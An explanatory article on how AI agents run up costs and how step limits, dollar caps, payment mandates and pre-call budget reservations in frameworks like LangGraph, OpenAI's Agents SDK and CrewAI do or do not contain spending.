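# Hard budget caps and spending mandates for AI agents, and the limits they leave unsaid

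## Stated, enforced and unspoken limits on an agent's spending

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, carries out a task by taking actions such as searching the web, editing files, filling in forms and paying for things. Almost all of these actions cost somebody money. Some people tell the agent how much it may spend, and some rely on software that blocks spending past a set amount. Many do neither and expect the agent to judge how much is too much.

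### How an agent runs up a bill

Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview*, a guide for programmers, defines an agent as an application that completes a task by planning its own steps and calling tools. A tool is any ordinary software the model can call, such as a web search or a calendar. The programmer Simon Willison says more briefly that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

An agent's cost depends on its loop. Suppose a user types "book me a hotel for the conference". The agent framework, the software that runs the loop, sends that sentence to the model with a list of the available tools. The model cannot open a calendar itself, so it returns text that names the calendar tool and the event to look up. The framework runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which then returns a request for a hotel search. The same steps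 repeat for prices, reviews, the booking form and the payment. The loop ends when the model returns a reply without a tool request, such as a message that the room is booked.

Anthropic calls one pass through this loop a turn. It says that asking which files are in a folder might take two or three turns, while asking the agent to rework part of a program and update its tests can lead to dozens of tool calls. Without a limit, the loop runs until the model stops requesting tools.

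Model providers charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Each turn uses more tokens than the last because the model receives the whole conversation again, and the customer pays again for everything already in it. An agent that starts with *s* tokens and adds *a* per turn sends *ns* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens to the model over *n* turns. If it starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and adds 2,000 tokens of search results and replies per turn, it sends 140,000 tokens over ten turns and 480,000 over twenty, so doubling the turns more than triples the input. Providers store the unchanged part of the conversation and charge less for it, so the bill still grows, but more slowly than the token count.

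*AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, a page of advice from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, explains that a tool call adds two charges, one for the outside service and one for the tokens the model uses to process the result. A hotel search may be cheap to run, but if it returns forty descriptions, processing them may be expensive.

The hotel room will probably cost far more than everything else combined. It is also billed separately, and a limit on one bill doesn't restrict the other. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a spending cap that Anthropic offers on a single agent session, which counts only the price of model tokens. An agent under a $5 cap of this kind could book a $900 suite and stay well under the cap.

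### Three kinds of limit on one booking

A stated limit is one the user writes into the request, such as "book me a hotel for the conference, under $250 a night". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), quotes a similar example that OpenAI recently added to the document describing how its models should behave, in which a user asks for chicken pad thai from somewhere nearby "if it's under $20". The model receives a stated limit as text, like the rest of the request, so the limit holds only as far as the model follows it. Neither user says whether the limit covers extras, such as tax and breakfast for the hotel or delivery and a tip for the food.

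A hard cap is a limit enforced by software outside the model, which blocks further spending once the agent reaches the limit. For example, the user's employer might give the agent a payment card that declines any charge over $1,000. The card declines the charge whether or not the model knows about the limit, understands it or agrees with it.

The user in the example typed neither of these. That leaves the implicit limit, the unstated maximum the user would accept being spent on the task. It covers more than money. A colleague given the same request would look for an ordinary room within reach of the venue, at the conference rate if the organisers had arranged one, and at a price the employer would reimburse without question. They would accept a higher price in a week when hotels across the city were full. They would book that day or the next, before the good rooms were taken, and would compare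 only a handful of hotels, because the user wouldn't want them to spend two days on it.

*HotelQuEST* (Hadad, Iskander and colleagues, 2026) records expectations like these in a dataset. Twenty-two people wrote hotel requests as they would naturally put them to a search system, then added notes spelling out anything they had assumed. One person wrote "Hotel for a solo traveler" and explained in the note that they wanted affordable hotels or hostels in safe neighbourhoods. The request didn't mention price, but its writer would have considered an expensive hotel a wrong answer. Of the 214 requests, 73.4% had such a note. The writers also graded each request by how long the search should take: up to about five minutes for a simple one, five to fifteen for a moderate one, and longer for a complex one. So people can also put a rough figure on effort, at least when a researcher asks them to.

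OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier edition of the document that Mowshowitz discusses, has a worked example very similar to the conference hotel case. A user asks the assistant to plan a business trip to London, find a hotel near Canary Wharf, and book everything through a saved travel account. The user gives dates but no price. In OpenAI's recommended reply, the assistant first lists what it proposes to do, including a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline for all the reservations, and asks whether that is right. The $4,000 is a guess at the user's implicit limit, and the user can make it a stated limit by saying yes.

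That reply takes the user a few seconds, which is hard to object to for a trip worth thousands of dollars but would be maddening for a sandwich. OpenAI's 2025 text allows for this too, by having the assistant assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person wants, and avoid trivial questions. It also counts direct purchases among the side effects that an assistant should keep down, and adds that merely generating tokens can use up the user's time and money. OpenAI published a new edition on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says the company wants models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". An unstated budget is such a situation. According to thezvi, the new edition also makes controlling side effects a default that users can explicitly override, which they could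 not do before.

### Why people leave the number out

The simplest reason for leaving a spending limit unsaid is that people do not tell each other what they think the other already knows. The philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity holds that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how well AI systems advise people who live under severe restrictions, uses the maxim to explain why a refugee without papers might ask how to feed a family and never mention the papers. The same applies to a hotel booking, though the stakes are much lower. An employee who has travelled for the same firm for ten years does not think to mention its price range. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) describe such omissions generally as requirements that users "expect but never explicitly state", and they also trace them to reliance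 on shared context. An agent that has just started work may have very little of that context.

Sometimes the user could not give a spending limit even if asked. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into its goal, context and constraints, and notes that users may lack the time or knowledge to specify all three. In the hotel example, the goal is a confirmed room, the context is which conference and whose card, and the price limit is a constraint. Someone who has never been to the host city may have no idea what a room there costs, and so may not know their limit until they see the price.

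Users may also withhold their budget because they distrust the AI agent. Rosen (2018), in *Why Some Travel Agents Ask for Budgets Up Front*, writes that customers of human travel agents hesitate to reveal what they would pay. A seller who learns that the budget is $300 has little reason to offer a room at $220. It is unclear how far people extend this caution to software that is supposed to work for them, but a user who suspects the booking agent of favouring certain hotels has the same reason to withhold a budget.

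Incomplete instructions are common. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) reports that in 56% of 100 randomly sampled sessions with coding agents, the user's first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. That figure covers requirements of all kinds, so it does not measure how often people leave a budget unstated. It does suggest that people would often fail to follow the advice to "just state your limits", since they regularly omit even requirements they care about.

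### The mechanisms and where they act

When the instruction sets no spending limit, the software around the agent may still enforce one. Avilla writes, "An unattended agent has no natural stopping point on cost", and several industries have built their own stopping points.

The oldest and crudest limit on an agent's spending is the step limit, a maximum number of model calls or action rounds in one run. It is easy to enforce because the framework only has to count steps, but twenty steps can cost two cents or twenty dollars. A cap in money is closer to what people care about, but its effect depends on when the check runs. A pre-call check tests whether a model call's estimated cost fits the remaining budget. A post-call check compares the running total with the cap after the customer already owes money for the call, so it can block only the next one. Overshoot is spending beyond a hard cap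 before enforcement takes effect.

An alert that spending has reached a threshold doesn't stop the agent, which can keep spending until someone responds. AWS therefore tells its customers to enforce budgets as "pre-invocation checks, not alerts after the fact", with separate limits per cycle of the loop, per task and per day. It also recommends throttling, which slows an agent's requests as the daily budget runs low, and placing the controls outside the agent's own loop, so that nobody can bypass them by prompting the model. By that standard, a budget that exists only in the model's instructions is stated but not enforced.

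A payment system can use a scoped payment credential to restrict an agent's purchases, a mandate to record what the person approved, or both. A scoped payment credential is a payment authorisation that works only for a set seller, amount or period, such as a card number good for up to $900 at one hotel chain until Friday. A mandate is a signed, machine-checkable record of what an agent may buy or pay. For the conference, it might state that the agent may book one room for three nights at no more than $900. The traveller's digital signature lets a hotel or payment company verify that the traveller agreed to those terms.

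| Mechanism | What it counts | Who enforces it | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step limit | Model calls or action rounds | Agent framework | Before the next round |
| Hard cap on model use | Tokens, or their price | Framework, model provider or cloud company | Before a call, or after it and in time for the next |
| Throttling | Use measured against a budget | Cloud company | During the spending |
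| Alert | Money spent so far | Nobody; the provider sends a message | After spending passes a threshold |
| Scoped payment credential | Money, by seller and period | Payment network or card issuer | Before the payment goes through |
| Mandate | The terms of a purchase | Sellers and payment companies that check it | Before the payment goes through |

Each system that enforces a spending limit has data on only part of the bill. If an agent runs four hundred searches and then books a $900 room, the payment company has a record of only the booking. The agent framework can count the searches, but it doesn't have the room's price unless a developer has connected it to the payment.

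A limit can also change from one kind to another. In 2025, OpenAI suggested that an assistant record the user's agreed scope in a structured form, with fields for the maximum cost and the latest time, so that the platform could enforce it. The $4,000 for the London trip would start as a guess, become a stated limit when the user confirmed it, and become a hard cap when the platform enforced it.

### What a cap leaves to judgement

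Any of the blocking mechanisms in the table can serve as a backstop, which is a control that limits the loss when the agent's own judgement fails. The employer's $1,000 card limit is a backstop against serious failures, set high enough not to interfere with normal bookings. If the agent books a $950 room for a traveller who would have balked at anything over $600, the card limit has worked as intended, but the traveller will still be angry. This is overspending within the cap, meaning spending above the implicit limit but below the hard cap.

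Lowering a cap can make it match the traveller's implicit limit only if somebody has first worked out that limit for the particular task, city and week. If the traveller works it out, the limit is no longer implicit, and they have done the work they hoped to hand over. Otherwise the cap is a guess, and a low guess can block a purchase the traveller wants. For example, a $600 card limit blocks the booking in a week when every room in town costs $650, even if the traveller would gladly have paid that.

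A plain cap may be enough where tasks repeat or the sums are trivial. A company that runs the same task thousands of times a month can learn from its bills what the task should cost and set the cap just above that, so the agent doesn't have to infer a limit. Many users would also not care whether an agent used forty or ninety cents of computing to find the room. Even then, the agent needs some budget awareness, the ability to estimate what a task still needs and to see when it cannot finish within budget. Without it, a cap can stop the work after the money is spent but before the room is booked.

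The practical question about these mechanisms is which kinds of spending each one stops and which it lets through. A second question is whether an agent operating under all of them still has to work out what the person would have said about money, time and effort if asked.

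## Step limits and the recorded cost overruns of agent frameworks

Whether a step limit would prevent overspending depends on how agents overspend in practice. The most detailed public record of this is a collection of programmers' complaints in *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026). It lists 63 cases in which software built on a language model cost more than intended, along with 47 supporting entries that document a missing or faulty spending control. The entries come from 21 projects, most of them agent frameworks, and run from 2023 to April 2026.

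### How Khan built the catalogue

Khan, an independent researcher, studied projects on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults in public threads called issues. A project qualified if it had at least 1,000 stars (similar to bookmarks), a tag such as "llm-agent", and either a budget setting or an issue whose title mentioned runaway costs. Khan searched these projects' issues for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. Each issue kept had to report a dollar loss or a multiplied token count, describe a specific mechanism, or include an acknowledgement of the problem from someone who runs the project.

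A second rater then labelled the issues without seeing Khan's labels, marking each as a fault the project had fixed, a fault it had not fixed, a maintainer's comment on the design, or a request for a new feature. The two raters agreed on 89.4% of 113 ratings. Raters who chose at random in the same proportions would agree about 35% of the time, so Khan reports Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Kappa is (0.894 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35), or 0.837, which is high.

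That figure doesn't show that the count of 63 is reliable, though. Khan separately sorted the issues into 63 confirmed overruns, 28 gaps that a maintainer had acknowledged, 14 feature requests and 5 borderline cases, and describes this as an editorial grouping. An overrun counts as "confirmed" if a user reported reproducible symptoms in a public issue, whether or not anyone checked the amount against an invoice.

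Khan also divided the issues into eight mechanisms, but agreement on these was only 0.44. In one issue, a user tried to turn off retries after a timeout, but the framework ignored the setting. That issue could go under retry loops or ignored settings, and many others are as hard to place, so the counts per mechanism below are rough. Khan reports this second rating in the section on limitations but denies a few lines later that it took place.

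The catalogue shows that the same faults recur in independently written projects, but not how often agents overspend. Khan chose projects partly because they had had cost trouble, and nobody counted the runs that finished cheaply. To test whether the search terms had produced the recurrence, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without regard to cost complaints, collected 3,461 issues and read 186 of them. Twelve of the 20 projects had at least one qualifying issue. This makes the recurrence more believable, although only one person rated the second sample and it still gives no rate per run. The yearly totals (18, 25, 52, and 15 for part of 2026) don't show that the problem is getting worse, because far more people were using agents by 2025.

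Khan also remarks that nobody in the catalogued cases prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is almost inevitable in a catalogue of overruns, because users whose software stopped in time have little reason to complain.

### Where the money went

Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 of the 110 issues. An agent calls a tool, receives an error and tries again with much the same request, which fails for the same reason. Khan reproduced one such case from LangGraph, a popular agent framework. Eight calls cost only about half a cent, but nothing in the loop itself would stop the agent from making more.

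A more expensive loop occurred in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A model can process only so much text at once, so when a conversation nears that limit, the agent replaces it with a summary, a process called compaction. If the agent then reads a large file, the conversation fills up again and needs another compaction. Each summary costs money because the model has to read a nearly full conversation to write it. One user spent $235 in four days this way.

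Anthropic patched the fault two days after that user reported it, but the loop recurred in other forms. Another report in the catalogue links to at least ten more of the same pattern, filed between August and December 2025. *Claude Code Cache Crisis*, a user's blog post, lists a fix for a "cascading compression loop" in the version released on 1 April 2026. According to Anthropic's current troubleshooting guide, Claude Code stops retrying and shows an error if the conversation refills immediately after compaction several times in a row. This safeguard is more precise than a step limit because it responds to a lack of progress and doesn't interrupt long, productive sessions.

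Other coding agents have had similar trouble. In *Codex agent stuck in infinite read/search loop ("Context automatically compacted") on macOS*, a user of OpenAI's Codex describes an agent that ran for over three hours, repeatedly planning to read some files, compacting its context, losing what it had read and starting over. Khan's catalogue has no entries from closed products such as the code editor Cursor, but a complaint on Cursor's forum, *Agent enters infinite loop re-reading the exact same file range*, reports that an agent ran up a large bill within minutes by repeatedly opening the same part of one file.

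Growing context accounts for 13 issues. These cases involve sudden jumps, beyond the growth that is normal in any agent's loop. In the framework Mastra, a component that monitors the agent's history sent as many as 2 million tokens to a model in a single call. Khan lists a related case under images: a LangChain program passed a picture to the model as a text string of 254,201 tokens, 31 times what the model could accept. Shortening the history automatically would reduce such bills, but a maintainer of the framework smolagents rejected the idea because it "would introduce silent errors". For example, an agent that has lost the conference dates from its history may keep its bill low but book the wrong week.

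Hidden costs, where the user cannot see what the agent is spending or sees a wrong figure, make up 22 issues. They are one of the two mechanisms on which the raters agreed well. Four reports about the framework Pydantic AI, for example, concern missing or incorrect token counts. Any budget check that relies on those counts will also be wrong. *WARNING*, a Cursor user's post from February 2026, describes a jump of 96 million tokens in a session that was producing no new code. Most were cached (stored) tokens, which providers discount, but at a tenth of an illustrative $3 per million they would still cost about $29.

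Delegation accounts for 11 issues. A main agent can split a job among several sub-agents that work at the same time and draw on one budget. Suppose $1 remains and three sub-agents are each about to make a 40-cent call. Each one checks the budget, finds $1 and goes ahead, because none of the others has recorded its spending yet, and together they spend $1.20. Khan reproduced this fault with three sub-agents, which exceeded the budget in all 30 trials. The remedy is to reserve the money before each call, so that after the first reservation the next sub-agent finds only 60 cents.

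In 12 issues, the framework had no working setting for a total budget because the setting was missing, had stopped working after an update, or did not count the cost of the prompt. A multi-agent example in Pydantic AI's documentation failed on its own default token limit. Khan also found developers using step limits to control cost in LangGraph and CrewAI.

The largest loss in the catalogue doesn't fit neatly into this list. One user of Danswer, an open-source tool for searching a company's documents, reported about $2,150 (€2,000) in unintended spending. This report accounts for most of the money lost in the catalogue, so an average loss per incident would mean very little.

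### What the step limits count

Software companies encourage using step limits to control cost. UiPath, a business automation company, announced a maximum of between 1 and 100 iterations in its release notes, *Notas de la versión de los agentes* (2025), and listed cost control first among the benefits. Three widely used frameworks have a comparable setting, but each counts something different.

LangGraph, made by the company LangChain, represents an agent as a graph. Each node is a function that does some work, such as calling the model or running tools, and the edges determine which node runs next. LangChain's *Graph API* explains that the graph runs in super-steps. All the nodes that are ready run in parallel and count as one super-step, while nodes that run one after another count separately. The `recursion_limit` setting caps the number of super-steps in one run. When a run exceeds it,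 LangGraph raises an error that ends the run. According to LangChain's *GraphRecursionError*, this is meant to prevent infinite loops.

In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a thread on LangChain's forum, nirgi reported a successful run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls under a limit of 50. Another member, pawel-twardziak, explained why the run stayed within the limit, which counts super-steps. Each model call took one super-step, and so did each batch of tool calls, regardless of its size. The model had requested its tools in about 16 batches, so the whole run used roughly 33 to 35 super-steps.

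A basic agent of this kind needs 2*n* super-steps for *n* model calls: one to start, *n* for the calls and *n* − 1 for the rounds of tool use between them. A limit of 50 therefore allows 25 model calls. Adding a function that runs before every model call, such as one that trims the history, uses another super-step each time, so the same limit allows only 16 calls.

LangGraph's default step limit depends on the programming language. In Python it has been 10,007 super-steps since version 1.1.4, while the JavaScript edition of LangChain's *Graph API* still gives 25. By the 2*n* rule, a basic agent can make about 5,000 model calls in Python before LangGraph stops it, and 12 in JavaScript. To troubleshoot in Python, LangChain advises looking for an endless loop and, if the graph is simply complex, raising the limit. Its example of a higher limit is 1,000, about a tenth of the current default.

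When a LangGraph run hits its step limit, the program that started it receives an error and no result. The agent's work so far is lost to that program unless the developer arranged to keep it. The developer can save the state after each super-step, which also lets them resume the run later with a higher limit, or set a separate limit on model calls or tool calls that ends the run normally. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* describes a countdown called `RemainingSteps`, which the developer's code can read to finish before the steps run out.

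OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, uses a simpler count, the number of turns. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, a turn is one pass through the usual agent loop, consisting of one model call and any tool calls it leads to. The next turn begins after the SDK runs those tools or, if the model hands the task to another agent, switches to that agent. If the number of turns exceeds `max_turns`, the SDK raises a `MaxTurnsExceeded` error. The default limit is 10 turns, according to Tessl's *Core Agents*, an independent guide to version 0.6.0.

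OpenAI's reference shows that the error object has a place for the run's messages and model responses, but a developer has to know to look there. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user of OpenAI's forum reports being unable to retrieve the output or the last tool result, although some of the work seemed to be complete. When asked on GitHub about a gentler way to end a run, a maintainer replied, "We don't have anything amazing here right now". OpenAI has since let developers supply a function that returns a prepared answer instead of the error. Its example answer is "I couldn't finish within the turn limit. Please narrow the request." This is more polite than an error message, but it doesn't describe what the agent did.

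In CrewAI, several agents divide a list of tasks. The `max_iter` setting is the maximum number of iterations an agent can perform on a single task, where an iteration is one round of reasoning and tool use. CrewAI's *Customizing Agents* gives a default of 25, as does *Agent API reference*, an independent guide. Because the count restarts with each task, a crew with six tasks can run up to 150 iterations without any agent exceeding its limit. Retries inside the framework may not count toward the limit. In ten of Khan's test runs, CrewAI used up its internal retries on badly formatted tool requests and failed before `max_iter` could apply.

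When an agent reaches its step limit, CrewAI makes it answer with whatever it has gathered so far. The user gets something for the money, but the answer may look just like one based on finished research.

| Setting | What it counts | Default | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph `recursion_limit` | Super-steps in one run | 10,007 (Python), 25 (JavaScript) | Error; work lost unless the developer saved it |
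| OpenAI Agents SDK `max_turns` | Model calls in one run, with the tools they lead to | 10 (version 0.6.0) | Error, or an answer the developer prepared |
| CrewAI `max_iter` | Reasoning rounds by one agent on one task | 25 | The agent answers with what it has |

### Why steps are a poor stand-in for money

Suppose an agent makes one model call per step, starts with 2,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per step. The earlier formula for a resent conversation then simplifies to 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1) tokens over *n* steps. At an illustrative $3 per million input tokens, the agent reads 650,000 tokens for $1.95 in 25 steps, and 2,550,000 tokens for $7.65 in 50. Doubling the step limit therefore nearly quadruples the worst-case cost. The fiftieth step alone costs 30 cents, 50 times as much as the first.

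This calculation leaves out the text the model writes, charges for tools, and the discount for cached tokens. The discount matters most. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for the part of the conversation the model has already read, 25 steps cost about 33 cents and 50 cost about $1.04. These totals are much smaller, but doubling the steps still more than triples the bill. Output text would add a roughly constant amount per step, so the bill would grow by a somewhat smaller factor.

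The cost of a run depends on the size of each step as well as the number of steps. If each step adds 20,000 tokens, as it might when the agent reads long web pages, the cost of 25 steps in the first calculation rises tenfold to $19.50. The cost also depends on the model. In one of Khan's tests, an agent limited to four turns spent 0.17 cents using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 4.9 cents on the same task using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, about 28 times as much.

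Another problem is that LangGraph counts copies of a node running at the same time as one super-step. A developer can have the graph start a copy for each item on a list whose length is unknown until the agent runs. If the conference traveller's agent finds a hundred hotels and starts a hundred copies, each of which calls the model to assess one hotel, LangGraph counts one super-step while the provider bills for a hundred model calls.

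A developer who knows the task well can still turn a step limit into a rough cap on the model bill. If each model call costs at most 5 cents, 20 calls cost at most a dollar. This requires an upper bound on the size of the conversation, a fixed model, and a setting that counts calls. Even then, a cap in dollars would be more direct, and the developer could change models without recalculating the limit.

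### Endless loops, expensive steps and unfinished work

A step limit stops loops that would otherwise run forever, such as the retrying agent and the agent that keeps rereading one file, provided the framework counts each repetition. But a run can get expensive before it reaches the limit. If an agent keeps its conversation at around 100,000 tokens by compacting it, 5,000 model calls read 500 million tokens. At $3 per million without caching, that costs about $1,500 before LangGraph's Python default ends the run. A default this high protects against a loop that runs for weeks, but most people would want to stop paying long before then.

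The limit also applies to only one run at a time. The Claude Code user's $235 accumulated over four days, and if it came from separate sessions, the count toward the limit would have restarted at zero in each one.

A step limit doesn't stop a single expensive step. Mastra's call of 2 million tokens would cost $6 at the illustrative price, three times as much as the 25-step run above. The same is true of purchases, since paying $950 for a room counts as one tool call, just as checking the weather does.

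A limit that is too tight can stop useful work just before the end. Suppose the agent in the calculation needs 26 steps and has a limit of 25. The missing step would cost about 16 cents. If the framework raises an error and the developer hasn't saved the state, the user has paid $1.95 for nothing. Starting again with a higher limit costs another $2.11, nearly doubling the price of the task. On the LangChain forum, pawel-twardziak recommends setting separate limits on model and tool calls to suit the product. He also recommends a recursion limit five to ten times higher than the longest run should need, so that it stops only runaway loops.

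The timing can also leave the user unsure whether a purchase went through. In the OpenAI loop, tools requested on the last permitted turn still run, and the SDK raises the error only when it would start the next turn. If the conference agent submits the booking form on turn ten of ten, the hotel takes the payment, but the run ends before the model can report it. The traveller sees an error, reasonably assumes the booking failed, and may well ask the agent to try again.

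## Dollar caps checked before or after each model call

A developer can cap an agent's spending in dollars without converting the budget into a number of steps. The software can compare the agent's total spending so far with the cap, either before or after each model call.

Suppose an agent with a $1.00 cap has spent $0.96, and its next call could cost up to $0.30. Software that checks after each call lets this one through because $0.96 is below the cap. If the call costs the full $0.30, the total reaches $1.26 before the software blocks anything. Software that checks before each call compares the $0.30 with the remaining $0.04 and refuses the call, so the total stays at $0.96.

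The pre-call check can block a call that the budget would have covered, because 30 cents is only the most the call could cost. If the call actually costs 3 cents, the post-call check lets the agent finish its work for $0.99, while the pre-call check stops it.

### Six spending controls on the same retry loop

Besides cataloguing overruns, Khan built a pre-call control, also called Token Budgets. Khan compared it with five other controls on the same task, based on the LangGraph retry loop from the catalogue.

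Three of the five rivals were step limits: 20 super-steps in LangGraph, five iterations in CrewAI, and four turns in a similar framework called AutoGen. Khan included these because developers use them to control cost. The other two count money after each call. One is a callback, a function the framework runs whenever a model call finishes. Khan wrote it in the style of a tool called AgentGuard. The other is LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests from a company's programs to model providers and tallies the spending.

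In the main test, Khan used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, set a cap of $0.02 and ran each system 30 times. All five rivals exceeded the cap in every run, and Token Budgets never did. However, Khan had turned off the randomness in the model's replies, so the 30 runs were nearly identical, and Khan suggests treating them as one observation per system. Another 160 runs of Token Budgets, at several levels of randomness, are better evidence. In those runs, it never exceeded the cap or wrongly refused a call.

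Khan also ran a smaller test with a cap of $0.0054 and ten runs per system on each of three models. The percentages are average spending as a share of the cap.

| Control | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, 20 super-steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% | No run completed |
| AutoGen, 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| AgentGuard-style callback | 116% | 168% | 113% |
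| LiteLLM, post-call | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Token Budgets, pre-call | 12% | 0% | 34% |

Under AutoGen's limit of four turns, spending reached a third of the cap on one model and nine times the cap on another. The two post-call controls did much better. Their worst result, 168%, was an overshoot of only about a third of a cent. The percentage is high because the cap was so small that a single call used up a large part of it. With one agent making one call at a time, a post-call check can overshoot by at most the price of one call. That hardly matters under a $20 cap unless the call is enormous, like Mastra's request of 2 million tokens.

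On Haiku 4.5, Token Budgets got its 0% by refusing the first call, which it estimated might not fit the cap, so the agent did no work and spent nothing. In separate runs without a cap, an agent using the same model gave up on its own after three steps, having spent only 66% of the cap amount. A control that refuses every call will never overshoot, so a fair comparison needs more than a count of overshoots.

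These results did not depend on Khan's tool being written in Rust, a programming language with unusually strict rules. A four-line Python counter that used the same cost estimate also had 0 overshoots in 30 runs. The quality of the estimate mattered much more. When Khan simulated the pre-call check with a cruder estimate, spending reached 168% of the cap on Haiku 4.5, the same as with the post-call controls, and 153% on Llama.

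The LiteLLM result applies to an older version. According to LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*, the gateway now sets money aside before each request by default, much as Token Budgets does.

### How a reservation works

Both systems follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Estimate the most the call could cost, using the length of the request, the maximum length of the reply and the provider's prices.
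2. Refuse the call if that amount is more than the remaining budget.
3. Otherwise, reserve the amount by subtracting it from the budget.
4. Make the call.
5. Return the difference between the reservation and the actual charge.

The estimate has to be an upper bound. The exact number of tokens in a request depends on how the provider splits up the text, but each token is at least one byte long, so counting every byte as a token gives a crude but safe estimate of the text's length.

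Suppose the conference agent sends 40,000 characters of hotel descriptions, which the provider counts as 10,000 tokens, and limits the reply to 4,000 tokens. At illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the software reserves 12 cents for the input, enough for one token per character, and 6 cents for the output, for a total of 18 cents. The input actually costs 3 cents. If the reply is 500 tokens long, it adds 0.75 cents, so the charge is 3.75 cents and the software returns 14.25 cents to the budget.

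Let *B* be the cap, *c*ᵢ the provider's charge for call *i*, and *r*ᵢ the amount still set aside for that call after any refund. Khan proves that, over *n* calls,

*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ ≤ *r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ ≤ *B*.

The second inequality holds because the software refuses any reservation that doesn't fit. The first holds if no single charge is larger than its reservation, and that depends on things the software can't control. The estimate must not undercount the input. The provider must respect the limit on the reply, charge the prices the software expects and report each call's usage truthfully. (Khan adds a technical condition about very large numbers.)

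Reasoning models can break the condition on reply length because they write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the provider charges for that text even when the customer never receives it. Khan reports that this reasoning can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer and that the usual output limit doesn't always cover it. If the software reserves 1.5 cents for a reply of 1,000 tokens and the model also produces 20,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, the output costs about 31.5 cents. Some providers let developers limit the reasoning separately, and Khan recommends setting that limit first and adding it to the reservation.

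False usage reports are harder to notice. If a provider reports half of what a call used, the software refunds too much and then lets the agent spend the refund. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions. None exceeded its cap when the provider reported usage truthfully, but 666 did when it reported half, and all 1,000 did when it reported a fifth, by an average of 138% of the cap. Checking the real bill after every three calls reduced that average to 23%. Providers have no obvious reason to understate usage, but Khan's catalogue includes reports of missing and incorrect token counts. A reply that the user cancels halfway may also never produce a final count. A cautious developer can stop giving refunds, but the agent will then use up its budget several times faster.

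LiteLLM can't work out the price of some requests in advance. For certain image and audio services, it can't reserve anything and relies on the spending it has already recorded. It also can't price a batch job, in which a customer submits a file of prompts to run later, because the request contains only the file's ID. LiteLLM releases its reservation once the provider accepts the job and records the cost when the job finishes. An agent that submits a huge batch can therefore exceed its cap even with reservations turned on.

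### Several agents spending from one budget

Agents that share a budget can exceed it even when each one checks the balance before its call. As in the delegation cases from Khan's catalogue, two sub-agents can both read a balance of $0.40 and spend $0.35 each before the software records either charge. Together they overspend by $0.30, even if both estimated their costs perfectly.

A reservation prevents this only if the software makes it in the same step as the check. Programmers usually do this with a lock, which makes other parts of the program wait until both are done.

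Khan tested both this remedy and splitting the budget in advance on the three-sub-agent fault from the catalogue. Each call cost 0.023 cents, but the software estimated it at 0.031 cents.

| Arrangement | Cap | Calls allowed, of 3 | Runs over the cap, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, no lock | 0.06 cents | 3 | 30 |
| Shared budget with a lock | 0.06 cents | 1 | 0 |
| Budget split three ways | 0.06 cents | 0 | 0 |
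| Budget split three ways | 0.10 cents | 3 | 0 |

Both remedies prevented the overshoot, but under the smaller cap they also blocked work that the budget could have covered. Two calls would have cost 0.046 cents, but the lock allowed only one because two reservations came to 0.062 cents, just over the cap. If a second sub-agent had waited for the first call's refund, it would have had 0.037 cents left, enough for its reservation. The split gave each sub-agent 0.02 cents, less than one reservation, so none could make a call. A split can also leave one sub-agent short of money while another has plenty, unless the program takes back money that sub-agents don't need.

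A lock works only if every programmer remembers to use it. Khan uses Rust to address this problem. In Rust, each value has one owner at a time, and the compiler, which checks code before it can run, enforces this rule. Khan's tool makes a budget a value that a program can hand over but not copy, so a main agent that gives 50 cents to a sub-agent can no longer spend those 50 cents itself. Khan translated the faulty program into Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all three.

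This protection is narrow because most agent frameworks use Python, which has no such rule, and even in Rust it covers only one running program. Microsoft found a related fault that the rule wouldn't catch in an early version of TokenOps, its system for controlling the cost of agent runs. A research agent and a summarising agent ran as separate programs under a shared cap of $2. Each program kept its own count starting from zero, so each could spend the full $2. The setup passed every test because each agent stayed within $2 by its own count. Microsoft fixed the fault by moving the count into a shared ledger that both agents read and update.

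Consulting a shared ledger takes time, so developers often relax the check. By default, TokenOps reads a local copy of the total and updates the shared one just after the call, so for a short time two agents can spend the same money. A stricter setting consults the shared ledger before every call. The programming library liter-llm has a "hard" mode that rejects requests once spending reaches the limit, but its notes describe this as "best-effort" when several requests run at once, because it records the cost only after the reply. It is therefore worth finding out whether a setting called a hard limit reserves money or only checks the balance.

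### The price of a strict cap

Khan's default method reserves about four to six times what a call ends up costing. The software returns the excess when the call finishes, so over-reserving doesn't affect a single agent until the budget is nearly gone. With many agents running at once, it limits them much sooner. If calls cost 4 cents each but reserve 20, a $1 budget can pay for 25 calls but allows only five at a time.

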